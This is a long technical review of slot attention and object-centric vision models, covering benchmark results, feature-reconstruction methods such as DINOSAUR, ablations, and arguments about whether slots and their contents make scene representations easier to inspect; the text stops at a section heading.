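Locatello and colleagues tested object discovery on three collections of synthetic images: CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, Multi-dSprites images with up to five flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes images with three Tetris-like shapes. The table gives FG-ARI out of 100, computed from the decoder masks. The last row is the plain network with a fixed slot order.

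| Model | CLEVR, up to 6 objects | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 (one run excluded) |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Plain network | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

These were strong results for 2020. The model scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of the CLEVR scenes, so colour was not its only cue. It scored 69.4 on white shapes against a black background, where overlapping shapes have no visible border between them.

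The excluded run on Tetrominoes, one of five, had learned to cut the image into stripes. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training helps prevent this. The run's reconstruction error was much higher than normal, so a developer could spot the failure without true masks. However, a low error does not guarantee success, because Zhang and colleagues report that some of their slot attention runs reconstructed images well without separating the objects.

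Zhang and Wang (*Meta-probabilistic Modeling*, 2026) trained slot attention on Tetrominoes again, using fewer images. Slot attention averaged an ARI of 85.4 over five runs (standard deviation 13.9). A plain Gaussian mixture model, which grouped pixels mainly by colour, reached 77.4, so a high score on this dataset requires little information about objects.

Zhang and Wang's own model, which groups pixels by a clustering procedure close to slot attention's, offers a clearer test of the decoder's role. They tried two ways of rebuilding the image. Adding up the slots' pictures under masks, as the broadcast decoder does, scored 96.5. Treating each pixel as the product of a single cluster scored 52.9, because the model tended to merge objects of similar colour or shape. Zhang and Wang conclude that slot attention works because it approximately fits a probabilistic clustering model, and that the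 attention mechanism itself is less important. The gap between the two scores shows that performance also depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how slots produce pixels.

Slot attention usually spreads a uniform background over all its slots, a failure that FG-ARI cannot detect. When Locatello and colleagues trained five models with eleven slots each, only one gave the background its own slot. They suspect that the attention mechanism causes the spreading and say that it does not harm reconstruction. Reconstruction is unaffected because the decoder averages the slots' pictures, weighted by their masks. If every picture is the same grey at some pixel, the average is that grey whatever the masks are, so assigning the pixel to one slot would not reduce the training error.

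Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021), in *ClevrTex*, measured the effect with a score that includes the background. It pairs each true region with one predicted mask and averages their overlap. On CLEVR, slot attention had an FG-ARI of 95.9 but an average overlap of only 36.6, which varied widely between runs. Someone looking at a slot's decoder mask in such a model would often see the object along with part of the floor.

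### Why textures are hard for pixel reconstruction

Locatello and colleagues expected slot attention to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, as IODINE had, because both models use the same decoder and training error. Karazija and colleagues built a dataset that tests this. Its scenes resemble CLEVR's, with three to ten objects, but the objects and background have materials such as brick, fabric and forest floor, drawn from a set of 60. Slot attention's FG-ARI fell from 95.9 on CLEVR to 62.4 on these scenes, and its reconstruction error rose about elevenfold.

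Squared error can favour the wrong grouping. Suppose three objects of equal size share three slots, and each slot can produce only one flat shade between 0 and 1. Object A is half in bright light (0.8) and half in shadow (0.2). Objects B and C have shades of 0.50 and 0.56.

| Grouping | Error on A | Error on B and C | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One slot per object | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 |
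| A split in two, B and C merged | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

The grouping that matches the objects has fifty times the error of the grouping that doesn't. Real slots can produce more than a flat shade, so slot attention can reproduce a shaded CLEVR sphere easily, but a brick pattern takes much more information. Karazija and colleagues observed what this calculation predicts. Models that assign every pixel to a slot, including slot attention, mostly found regions of consistent colour and often split objects where the lighting changed. When a whole scene had a single material, the models that had worked at all tended to separate its lighter parts from its darker ones.

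The model with the lowest reconstruction error is not always the best at grouping. MONet had the lowest error on the textured scenes (146), but an average overlap of only 19.8. GNM, which looks for objects within small patches of the image, had the best overlap (42.3) but a much higher error (383). Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing detail may help a model find objects.

The collection also has simpler variants. With plain objects on textured backgrounds, slot attention's average overlap was 62.6, compared with 22.6 when both had textures and 36.6 on CLEVR. One possible reason is that a patterned background is hard to spread over all the slots, since each would have to store the pattern. However, slot attention was trained only once on each variant, and its results on CLEVR varied a lot.

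A stronger encoder can compensate for much of the difficulty. *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023) measured an FG-ARI of 59.2 for the original slot attention on these textured scenes, but cites a result of 91.3 for a version with a deeper ResNet encoder. Slot attention can therefore succeed on textures even when it is trained to reconstruct pixels. The ResNet was not enough on the harder images of MOVi-C, a collection of rendered scenes with realistic scanned objects in front of photographic backgrounds. Seitzer and colleagues found that the resulting masks scored 43.8 on FG-ARI, the same as a fixed grid of blocks that ignores the image.

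### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Seitzer and colleagues kept slot attention but changed what the model reconstructs. They argue that a model can reduce pixel error quickly by matching low-level properties such as colour, so pixel error is a weak training signal for finding objects. Their system, DINOSAUR, instead reconstructs the feature vectors of DINO, a vision transformer that other researchers had trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. These vectors tend to be similar across an object even where its pixels differ, as in the black and white patches of a cow.

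DINOSAUR works in four steps:

1. A frozen DINO network turns the image into patch features, $h$.
2. Slot attention groups these features into slots.
3. A decoder produces a rebuilt set of features, $y$, from the slots.
4. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert y - h \rVert^2$.

The simpler of its two decoders is a small network (an MLP) that works like the broadcast decoder, but with patches instead of pixels. It copies each slot to every patch position, adds a learned position code, and outputs a feature vector and a mask score for each position. The other decoder is a transformer that rebuilds the patches one at a time from all the slots and the patches it has already produced. It has no such masks, so Seitzer and colleagues use its attention over the slots instead.

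*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* tests DINOSAUR on MOVi-C and on MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene. It also tests plain k-means on the DINO features.

| Method | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| Slot attention, rebuilding pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| K-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
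| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

On MOVi-C, k-means comes within a point of DINOSAUR on mBO, so the features alone contain much of the grouping. K-means falls well behind on FG-ARI and on the crowded scenes of MOVi-E. DINOSAUR also found objects in photographs from Pascal and from COCO, whose everyday scenes often show dozens of objects. Its mBO on COCO was 31.6, which means its outlines were far from accurate, but pixel-based slot attention produced no meaningful groups there.

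DINOSAUR uses DINO both as the encoder and as the source of the target, so the improvement could have come from either. Seitzer and colleagues tested the two separately:

| Encoder | Rebuilding pixels | Rebuilding DINO features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | no better than fixed blocks | objects |
| DINO | stripes | objects |

The target mattered more than the encoder. With DINO features as the target and an MLP decoder, a ResNet trained from scratch reached an mBO of 27.9 on COCO, compared with 27.7 for the frozen DINO encoder. The encoder still affected how well the masks fitted objects on MOVi-C, where the ResNet's FG-ARI was close to DINO's (65.1 vs. 67.2) but its mBO was much lower (29.1 vs. 38.6).

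How the target network was trained also mattered. Features from four self-supervised methods all worked on COCO. Features from a transformer trained to classify images worked less well, with an FG-ARI of 26.0 against 36.9 for a DINO network of the same size.

The decoder influences what counts as one object. On MOVi-C, the MLP decoder scored higher on FG-ARI (66.0 against 55.7), while the transformer scored higher on mBO (42.4 against 35.0). On photographs, the transformer tended to put related things in one slot, such as several animals of the same kind, while the MLP separated them more often. Seitzer and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's access to the whole image and its greater power. The number of slots has a similar effect. On COCO, seven slots matched classes best, and nine to eleven matched individual objects best. A person inspecting a slot would need to know both settings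 to judge whether it is likely to represent one dog or all the dogs.

Other researchers have returned to rebuilding images, but with far stronger decoders. Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, blames the broadcast decoder's blurry output on its small convolutional network, which cannot reproduce the look of real objects. He replaces it with a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. An extra vector carries the background and lighting so that the slots can specialise in objects. Akan also adds a training term that rewards agreement between the encoder's and decoder's attention masks, which makes slots more likely to cover whole objects than fragments. *Slot-RAE* (2026) also uses a diffusion decoder and separates objects in cluttered COCO photographs without labels or a text model. Because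 a pretrained diffusion model already encodes a great deal about how images look, a realistic reconstruction is weaker evidence about the slots than with the broadcast decoder.

### Where the knowledge of objects lies

If DINO's features already group patches by object, slot attention may need few learned parts of its own. Joy and colleagues tested this on Pascal photographs. They fed 196 frozen DINO features per image into six slots and trained an MLP decoder to rebuild the features, as in DINOSAUR. They compared full slot attention with a version without its learned parts, which keeps only the competition and the weighted mean.

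Joy and colleagues tried four other clustering rules. The table shows averages over three training runs, with mBO and FG-ARI out of 100. "Slot masks" come from the grouping step and "decoder masks" from the decoder.

| Grouping rule | mBO, slot masks | mBO, decoder masks | FG-ARI, slot masks | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full slot attention | 38.3 | 35.3 | 18.6 | 0.382 |
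| Stripped slot attention | 37.4 | 32.2 | 15.5 | 0.390 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 0.417 |
| K-means | 30.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 0.425 |
| Soft k-means on a sphere | 19.1 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 0.437 |
| Stripped, with a sum instead of a mean | 19.2 | 22.2 | 49.9 | 0.464 |

The stripped version's slot masks scored less than one point of mBO below the full module's. When the true masks marked classes rather than individual objects, the two were level (40.9 for the stripped version against 40.8). The reconstruction error trained neither the encoder nor the grouping rule, so it cannot have shaped these masks, which come from DINO's features and the competition alone. On decoder masks, the stripped version trailed by three points, and the full module also reconstructed the features slightly better. Joy and colleagues take this to mean that the learned parts improve what the slots contain, while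 the simple procedure is enough for the grouping.

The FG-ARI column ranks the methods very differently. The highest score, 49.9, belongs to the version with a sum, in which most slots shrink to nothing. A single mask over the whole image gets the same FG-ARI on Pascal and nearly the same mBO as that version. The mBO results are therefore more reliable here. They range from 19.1 to 38.3, which shows that the grouping rule matters even when the features are fixed.

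The similar 2020 ablation by Locatello and colleagues had a less favourable result, with FG-ARI on CLEVR falling from 98.8 to 75.5. The most obvious difference is that the 2020 encoder had no pretraining and learned its features only from pixel error, whereas Joy and colleagues used features from DINO, which was already trained. This suggests that features from a network like DINO already contain most of the information about objects. When the features have to be learned from pixels, the module's learned parts contribute more, perhaps because they let the model adjust which patches count as similar.

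The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two papers' headline numbers come from different scores. Removing the module lowered FG-ARI from decoder masks, the only measure both papers report, by about a quarter in 2020 and nearly a fifth in 2026 (18.1 to 14.7). FG-ARI is a poor measure on Pascal, so these similar drops don't show that the two losses were alike, but they do make the comparison inconclusive. The images also differ, and the full module was almost perfect on CLEVR but far from it on Pascal, where there was less room for a large drop.

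Both tests also have limits. The 2020 ablation uses one simple image dataset, and its only score excludes the background. Joy and colleagues used one dataset and one encoder, and they note that reconstructing DINO features is easy. Both tests removed all the learned parts together, so neither shows which part matters most.

The experiments on DINOSAUR are firmer evidence because they change the target but keep the encoder the same. When Seitzer and colleagues trained slot attention to rebuild pixels from frozen DINO features, it produced stripes. Joy and colleagues got objects from frozen DINO features with no learned grouping. So the learned parts can lead slot attention away from a grouping already present in its input if the training target favors a different one. A direct test would strip the module of its learned parts and compare mBO scores on one dataset, using frozen DINO features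 in one run and an encoder trained on pixels in the other. Neither paper includes that experiment.

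## The case that slots make a scene representation easier to inspect

The claim that slots help people understand a model goes back to the original paper. Locatello and colleagues recommend in their broader impact statement checking the attention masks for unwanted specialisation, and argue that the masks "may serve as a step towards more transparent and interpretable predictions". They caution about using attention weights as explanations, especially when the module's input features mean nothing to a person. They had tested only artificial images, in which they expected slots to settle on objects.

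This claim is modest and concerns only masks. Later papers often call the slots themselves interpretable. There are five arguments for this: there are few slots, each has a mask, the same probe works on all of them, a person can remove or swap them one at a time, and everything the model later does with the image depends on them. Each argument relies on its own premise, and some are much more likely to be true than others.

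### Inspecting a cube and a sphere

Suppose a model that answers questions about images is given an image of a red cube and a blue sphere on a table, and it answers that the cube is blue. An inspector wants to find out why.

If the model uses slots, she looks through seven masks to find the slot that covers the cube, then runs a colour probe on its vector. If the probe returns "blue", the mistake had probably happened by the time the slot was filled. If it returns "red", she suspects the later stages, which may have used the sphere's slot instead. To test this, she deletes the sphere's slot and asks the question again. If the answer changes to "red", she has good evidence that they did.

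If the model uses a grid of 196 patch vectors, no single vector represents the cube. A researcher first has to decide which patches belong to it, by hand or with a clustering program. She can run a colour probe on each of them, but some patches straddle the cube and the table, and the results may conflict. To test whether the sphere caused the model's error, she has to replace every patch on the sphere, and perhaps others that picked up information about it inside the encoder. Nothing forced the model to treat her group of patches as a unit, whereas slots are at least the units that the rest of the model receives.

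### Few units, each with a mask

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, using an encoder that compresses 196 patch vectors per camera image into seven slots of 256 numbers each. A person can look at the seven slots' masks in a few seconds.

The argument also depends on each slot holding one recognisable thing, because having few vectors does not by itself make a representation easier to inspect. The same kind of encoder also produces a single vector that summarises the whole image, and that vector is no easier to understand than seven slots. In the robot study's clean episodes, some slots covered the cube, the goal marker and the arm, while the others covered background. In one image, a single slot covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly table. These examples are favourable and do not show how often slots match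 objects in general.

With the masks, an inspector doesn't have to guess where a slot's contents came from. But she has to know whether she is viewing an attention mask or a decoder mask, because the attention mask often covers much less of an object, as *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) also reports. Using the masks this way also assumes that a slot's vector describes what lies under its mask and little else. She can't confirm this from either mask, because a patch vector may already contain information from elsewhere in the image when the slot collects it.

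### One probe for every slot

Because all slots share a format, a probe that reads colour from one slot should work on any other. This assumes that slots encode a property in the same way whatever object they hold. The design encourages this, since the same learned maps fill every slot and the original model uses the same decoder for each one.

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested this on a large scale. They used five sets of synthetic images to train slot attention, three other object-based models, and VAEs that encode a whole scene in one vector. They then froze the models and trained probes on 10,000 images. A single probe took one object's vector at a time as input for the object-based models, whereas the probe for a VAE had to take in the whole vector and list every object at once.

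The object-based models allowed accurate predictions in most cases. The VAEs usually did worse, though not always by much, and a larger probe often didn't help. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that in the VAEs "the information is present but less easily accessible". This agrees with the earlier IODINE experiment, which ordered the objects artificially. For their main results, Dittadi and colleagues instead paired the VAE probe's predictions with the objects in whatever way fitted best, and the VAE still did worse.

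However, a VAE trained from scratch is a weak baseline. For inspection, the realistic alternative to slots is a grid of features from a large pretrained network, which this study did not include. Dittadi and colleagues say that the full potential of distributed representations remains unclear.

Researchers also use shared probes on photographs. *QASA* (2026) applies one small network to every slot to predict an object's category and centre in COCO images, but compares slot models only with one another. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Pascal photographs with slots from DINOSAUR. The probe named the object's class correctly 74.3% of the time, but its predictions explained only about a quarter of the variation in the objects' centre positions. With that probe, an inspector could therefore tell what an object was far better than where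 it was. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) points out that a probe's score also depends on how easily that type of probe can extract the information, so a low score does not prove that the slot lacks it. Inspectors can also probe only for properties they have thought of and have labels for.

*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) selects slots by training a simple probe on each one to predict the actions of an agent in a video, then ranking the slots by their probes' scores. The ranking agreed with what people found by looking at the slots. Policies (networks that choose actions) learned to imitate the agent from the top-ranked slots and failed completely with the rest. This is much better evidence than a picture, because choosing the wrong slot would have made the policy fail. With more than eight slots, though, the useful information was spread over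 two of them, so someone who inspected only the top-ranked slot would have missed part of it.

### Removing or swapping one object

Removing the sphere should require deleting only one vector with slots, whereas a grid requires editing many patches. Akan removes objects from COCO photographs by deactivating their slots, and moves objects between photographs by transferring slots. *Compositional Video Synthesis by Temporal Object-Centric Learning* (2025) extends this to video. In one example, it replaces a white dog with a black one while the rest of the scene continues.

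Such edits work only if a slot contains the whole object and nothing else. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that deleting a slot in a slot model with a diffusion decoder left part of the object behind because other slots also encoded it. Swapping backgrounds produced a mixture of the old and new ones for the same reason. To fix this, they measure how much the attention masks of each pair of slots overlap, merge the pair with the greatest overlap into a weighted average, and repeat until no pair overlaps too much. Merging made removals more complete and backgrounds cleaner, but they judged the edits by eye.

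Edits also depend on the decoder. With a broadcast decoder, a person can view the image decoded from one slot without the others. A diffusion decoder has to generate whatever was behind a deleted object, so a convincing edit is weaker evidence about the slots.

Dittadi and colleagues provide evidence on whether slots are separate. They gave one object in a scene an unfamiliar colour, shape or texture, and checked whether probes could still predict the properties of the others. Predictions for the altered object often became much worse, while predictions for the unchanged objects hardly suffered. This rules out serious interference between slots but not small effects, because a slot's vector can shift without changing the probe's prediction. Their conclusion that changing one object does not affect the representation of the others is therefore slightly too strong.

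### A single route to the output

The remaining argument is that slots can act as a bottleneck. If the later stages of a model receive the scene only through its slots, examining every slot covers all the information those stages get about the image. Li, Chapin and colleagues say of a robot's policy that "It only sees what its visual encoder keeps."

This argument assumes that the slots are the only source of information for the part of the model that uses them. That is easy to check from a diagram of the model, but also easy to violate. The policy in the robot study also receives the positions of the arm's joints and, in most versions, the location of the goal, so slots don't account for everything it does. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that planning systems no longer needed extra input about the robot's body once their slots matched objects well, which suggests that designers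 can sometimes remove such inputs.

In the robot study, the slot bottleneck improved performance. With the same policy, slots gave a success rate of 55.0%, compared with 32.6% for a single summary vector per camera and 31.7% for a coarse grid of 16 patches per camera. The full grid of 196 patches reached only 1.0%, but it used so much memory that the policy had to work from a single frame and plan one step at a time. The study therefore leaves open how slots compare with the full grid, which is the most important comparison for inspection. All of these figures come from one simulated task.

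A bottleneck narrows the search for the slot behind a particular answer to seven vectors, but she still has to alter them one by one to find it.

### Watching predictions object by object

The view has had most influence on work on world models, networks that predict how a scene will change, often in response to an agent's actions. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a simulated robot arm. It turns each video frame into slots, and a transformer predicts the next frame's slots from the earlier slots and the robot's actions. Given one frame, it can predict the next 50 by feeding its own predictions back in. A decoder draws each predicted slot as a separate picture with its own mask, so a person can compare the predicted future of one block with what actually happens to it. The networks that choose actions and estimate future reward also work from the slots.

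SOLD averaged 74.6% success on tasks where the robot had to find the object whose colour differed from the others. DreamerV3, a leading world model without slots, averaged 33.1%. A version of SOLD with an ordinary encoder achieved 6.9%, although it had five times as many parameters.

The decoded pictures can also help with debugging. Mosbach and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on random movements, which rarely lift a block off the table. When they kept both fixed, a lifted block dissolved in the decoded picture. Training them further during the task fixed this. Someone looking at the decoded picture of the block's slot could see the failure but couldn't tell whether the slot had lost the block or the decoder had failed to draw it.

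Their evidence for interpretability consists of pictures like these. From the sharp masks they conclude that "each slot isolates information about the specific object it represents", but a mask can be sharp while the vector also encodes a neighbouring object. They also show how strongly the network that chooses actions attends to each slot. In a block-pushing episode, it attended mostly to the robot and the target cube, very little to the distractors, and also to the goal marker as it looked 15 steps earlier, when it was last visible. This is a plausible account of how the network chose its action, but they did not report removing the marker's slot to see whether the action changed.

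Other papers offer less evidence. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) says object-based methods give "more interpretable and generalizable representations" and shows attention masks, but measures only the agent's performance. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also calls such representations "more interpretable" in passing.

Some newer designs are harder to inspect in one respect because they have no decoder to draw a predicted slot. *GOLeWM* (2026), for example, describes a world model that learns without reconstructing images. Its evaluation uses linear probes instead, and on a block-pushing task these read positions more accurately than from any other method in the comparison. But the probes read all the slots joined together, so the result doesn't show that each object's position is in its own slot. *Slot-MPC* (2026) presents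 a planner that chooses actions by reducing the distance between predicted slots and the slots of a goal image. In principle, an inspector could split that distance by object to see which object the plan is meant to move.

### Interpretable world models in alignment writing

Some people want interpretable world models to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that tools for reading and editing an advanced AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if the AI's plans and values stayed opaque. People could find a concept such as obedience in the world model and train the AI to aim at it, or discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on top.

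He thinks this is feasible for a reason similar to the argument about probes. Many parts of an AI would need to use the same world model, so its concepts would need a consistent format, and anyone who worked out the format could read the whole model instead of decoding one feature at a time. He admits that the evidence from existing systems is mixed. If a language model kept its facts about Rome in one place, editing it to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should make it mention the tower when the topic is Rome. Researchers who made this edit found that it did not. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he sets out a plan to build an interpretable world model as a separate system.

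The 2023 essay does not mention slot attention, and its units are general concepts such as "tree", whereas a slot holds one particular thing in one image. The closest link is a reply from a reader who was very optimistic about world models with interpretable pointers to objects such as chairs, but very pessimistic about capturing abstract things such as human values in the same way. If slots work as their advocates hope, they would provide such pointers to objects.

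## The case that a slot's contents must also be made readable

Researchers who hold the second view accept that slots separate objects, but they argue that each slot still mixes the properties of its object, so the problem with distributed codes recurs within the slot. An inspector who has found the slot that holds the cube still faces a list of 64 unlabelled numbers. She can use a colour probe to learn that the cube is red, but not where in the vector the colour is encoded or what else would change if she altered it.

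Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, call a slot "an entangled vector". Ordinary training does nothing to disentangle it, because the reconstruction error is the same whether colour occupies one number or all of them. If a fixed, reversible linear mix scrambled the slot's 64 numbers, the decoder's first layer could undo the mix, and the decoder could still produce the same image.

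Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022), in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, measured how mixed the properties are within slots. On simple scenes of coloured shapes, their probes read shape from the slots with 96% accuracy and colour with 91%. Two scores for how neatly the properties line up with individual numbers in the slot were 0.49 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect. So the properties were present in the slots but spread over several numbers. Spies and colleagues kept only slots whose attention mask had a single compact region, so these figures describe only well-formed slots.

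"Entangled" may be too strong a word. *LinSlot* (2026) reports that slots from several methods have a roughly linear structure, in which an object's vector is close to a sum of contributions from its properties, and it edits objects by adding and subtracting slot vectors. If that holds widely, colour has a consistent direction in slot space, even though no single number in the vector encodes it. Someone would still have to find that direction and interpret it, and most of the remedies below are meant to avoid that work.

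### Dividing a slot into blocks

SysBinder, the module that Singh and colleagues propose, divides each slot into blocks of equal size and tries to get each block to hold one property. The slots compete for patches exactly as in slot attention, and each slot collects its weighted mean. The changes come afterwards:

1. SysBinder cuts the weighted mean into as many segments as there are blocks.
2. Each block has its own GRU and MLP, which update it from its own segment only.
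3. Each block has a memory of learned vectors, called prototypes. The module compares the block with every prototype, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and replaces the block with the weighted average of the prototypes.

For block $m$ of slot $n$, with $d$ numbers per block and a memory $C_m$ whose rows are the prototypes, the third step is

$$s_{n,m} \leftarrow \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_{n,m} \cdot C_m^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \cdot C_m$$

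After this step, a block can only be a blend of its prototypes, which limits the information it can hold. The module trains by reconstructing images, and no block is assigned to colour in advance. People find out what each block represents after training.

Singh and colleagues tested the blocks on variants of CLEVR. They trained a probe for each property and measured how much it relied on each part of the slot. From this they computed disentanglement, which is high if each part matters for only one property, and completeness, which is high if each property depends on only one part. On two sets of plain scenes, SysBinder nearly doubled both scores compared with slot attention and other earlier models. It also worked on textured scenes, where most of the other models failed.

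The doubling flatters SysBinder somewhat. For the older models, a "part" was one of 64 numbers, whereas for SysBinder it was one of 8 or 16 blocks. Completeness is one minus the entropy of the probe's reliance, scaled so that an even spread over all parts gives zero. A property that depends equally on eight of 64 numbers therefore scores

$$1 - \frac{\log 8}{\log 64} = 0.5$$

while a property that depends on eight numbers inside one block scores 1. Part of the gain comes from counting in larger units. The ablations are better evidence, since they compare blocks with blocks. Removing the prototype memory left the masks and the probes' accuracy unchanged but lowered disentanglement and completeness significantly, so the memory does push different properties into different blocks.

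Singh and colleagues also swapped single blocks between two objects and decoded the result. Swapping the colour blocks exchanged the objects' colours but left their shapes unchanged. When they grouped many objects by the contents of one block, all the spheres in the textured scenes ended up in the same group, whatever their material.

The decoder mattered for this as well. SysBinder uses a transformer that rebuilds the image from all the blocks together. Replacing it with a spatial broadcast decoder lowered disentanglement and completeness by a large margin. In these experiments, the transformer therefore gave cleaner blocks but didn't allow each slot's picture to be viewed by itself.

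### Fixing the parts in advance

Finding out after training what each block holds takes work, and the answer can differ between training runs. In *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (2024), Majellaro, Collu and colleagues decide before training which numbers will hold shape, texture, position and size. They enforce the split by controlling what each part of the network receives. The shape encoder gets a filtered image that shows mainly edges, so it has little access to colour or material. The decoder that draws the masks receives only the shape numbers and a coordinate grid centred on the object and scaled to it. A second encoder sees the full image and fills the texture numbers, using the masks found by the shape encoder. Position and size take two numbers each.

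They then ran a test that most work on readable slots lacks. Besides predicting colour from the texture numbers, they trained probes to predict it from the shape numbers, where it should be absent, and did the same for the other properties. On Tetrominoes and Multi-dSprites, these reverse probes did about as well as guessing. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, colour did not leak into the shape numbers, but some information about material did, and some information about shape leaked into the texture numbers. On the textured scenes of ClevrTex, information leaked in both directions.

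Swapping textures between CLEVR objects produced clean pictures, although Majellaro and colleagues say they expected worse, given the probe results. A convincing swap is therefore weak evidence that part of a slot holds only one property, and this applies to SysBinder's swaps too.

### Replacing blocks with symbols

A block that held only colour would still be a list of numbers. Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Concept Binder*, argue that people need discrete symbols. In a table comparing eight methods, they give slot attention only a bracketed tick for whether people can inspect it, and a cross for whether people can revise it by correcting what the model has learned. SysBinder gets the same two marks, so in their view dividing a slot into blocks is not enough. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

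Their system starts from a trained SysBinder. On CLEVR, it has 16 blocks and 2,048 numbers per slot, or 128 numbers per block. The system then does the following:

1. It encodes a collection of images that each show one object, and keeps the slot that holds the object.
2. For each block separately, it groups the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of groups beforehand.
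3. For each group, it stores the average vector and a few typical examples, together with a symbol such as C4, the fourth group in block C.
4. Given a new object, it finds the stored vector nearest to each block and replaces the block with that vector's symbol.

An object then becomes a row of at most 16 symbols. To find out what C4 means, a person can look at objects that received it, or compare them with objects that received C5. She can also put a stored C4 vector into another object's slot and decode the image to see what changes. If two symbols both mean purple, she can merge them, and if the objects that received a symbol have nothing in common, she can delete it.

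Replacing 2,048 numbers with 16 symbols could easily lose most of the information. Stammer and colleagues checked whether it did by training decision trees to predict an object's properties from either the continuous blocks or the symbols. The table gives accuracy in percent for different numbers of labelled training examples. In CLEVR-Easy, the simpler dataset, only colour, shape and position vary.

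| Labelled examples | CLEVR, continuous | CLEVR, symbols | CLEVR-Easy, continuous | CLEVR-Easy, symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| 200 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| 50 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 91.1 | 95.9 |
| 20 | 79.1 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 94.2 |

The symbols perform almost as well as the numbers they replace, and better when there are few labels. Cruder ways of making SysBinder discrete did much worse. Replacing each block with its best-matching prototype gave 86.2% on CLEVR with 2,000 examples. Training SysBinder to be discrete from the start gave 36.5%, which is the average score from guessing among three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials.

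That last figure also shows that these averages exclude position. Position varies continuously, with no natural groups, and Stammer and colleagues found that blocks encoding it can split into a very large number of clusters. In a follow-up on one trained model, they rebuilt such a block's symbols to mean "left" and "right", and a classifier could then tell the two apart. Anyone who needed a more precise position would have to go back to the continuous numbers.

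### Solving Sudoku with the symbols

To see whether other programs could use the symbols, Stammer and colleagues built a visual Sudoku. Pictures of CLEVR objects replace the digits, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere and every 2 a green cube. A decision tree takes the symbols from up to ten example pictures per digit and learns which combination stands for which digit. It then translates the 51 filled cells into digits for an ordinary Sudoku program to solve. One wrong cell usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with ten examples per digit.

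| Source of the object descriptions | CLEVR-Easy | CLEVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True properties | 100 | 100 |
| Slot attention trained with property labels | 44.4 | 77.7 |
| Symbols, learned without labels | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Symbols after revision by GPT-4 | 61.8 | 27.8 |
| Symbols after simulated human revision | 70.1 | 49.0 |
| SysBinder's best-matching prototypes | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the two versions, the symbols solved about half the puzzles. The test is strict, because even though the decision tree misread only 1.35% of the pictures on CLEVR-Easy, half of all puzzles would contain at least one error if such errors fell at random. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points over three runs in both versions. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence about SysBinder itself, because the solver received its crude discrete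 version rather than its continuous blocks.

The two rows on revision show the effect of correcting the symbols. GPT-4 looked at example pictures for each symbol and listed the objects' properties. A program then deleted symbols whose examples had nothing in common and merged those that shared a property. When the solver had only one example per digit on CLEVR-Easy, revision raised the share of solved puzzles from 6.1% to 34.6%. With ten examples on CLEVR, revision made the results worse because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and the program deleted useful symbols.

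Stammer and colleagues did the "human" revision without a person. They trained a decision tree to predict the true properties from the symbols, then deleted the symbols that had little importance in the tree. Deleting them improved the result by about eleven points on CLEVR with ten examples. Someone looking at pictures might not pick the same symbols, because the tree was trained on correct labels, which a person inspecting an unlabelled model may not have.

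### Removing a shortcut

Readable symbols should also help people find and remove a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. In the training images of CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset made to test this, the large cubes of the first class are always gray, but in the test images they can be any colour. A neural classifier that worked from the symbols scored 99.2% on held-out images with the same bias but 79.3% on the test images, so it had learned to rely on gray.

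Stammer and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they retrained the classifier with a penalty whenever an estimate of each symbol's influence showed that the classifier was using gray. In the other, they set every symbol for gray to zero and retrained. Both helped, and the second worked better. A plain slot would have nothing so simple to switch off, and this experiment is their best practical case for readable contents. But it used a single trained model and scenes whose class depended on one object, and the researchers already knew what the shortcut was.

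### Reading "a large gray object"

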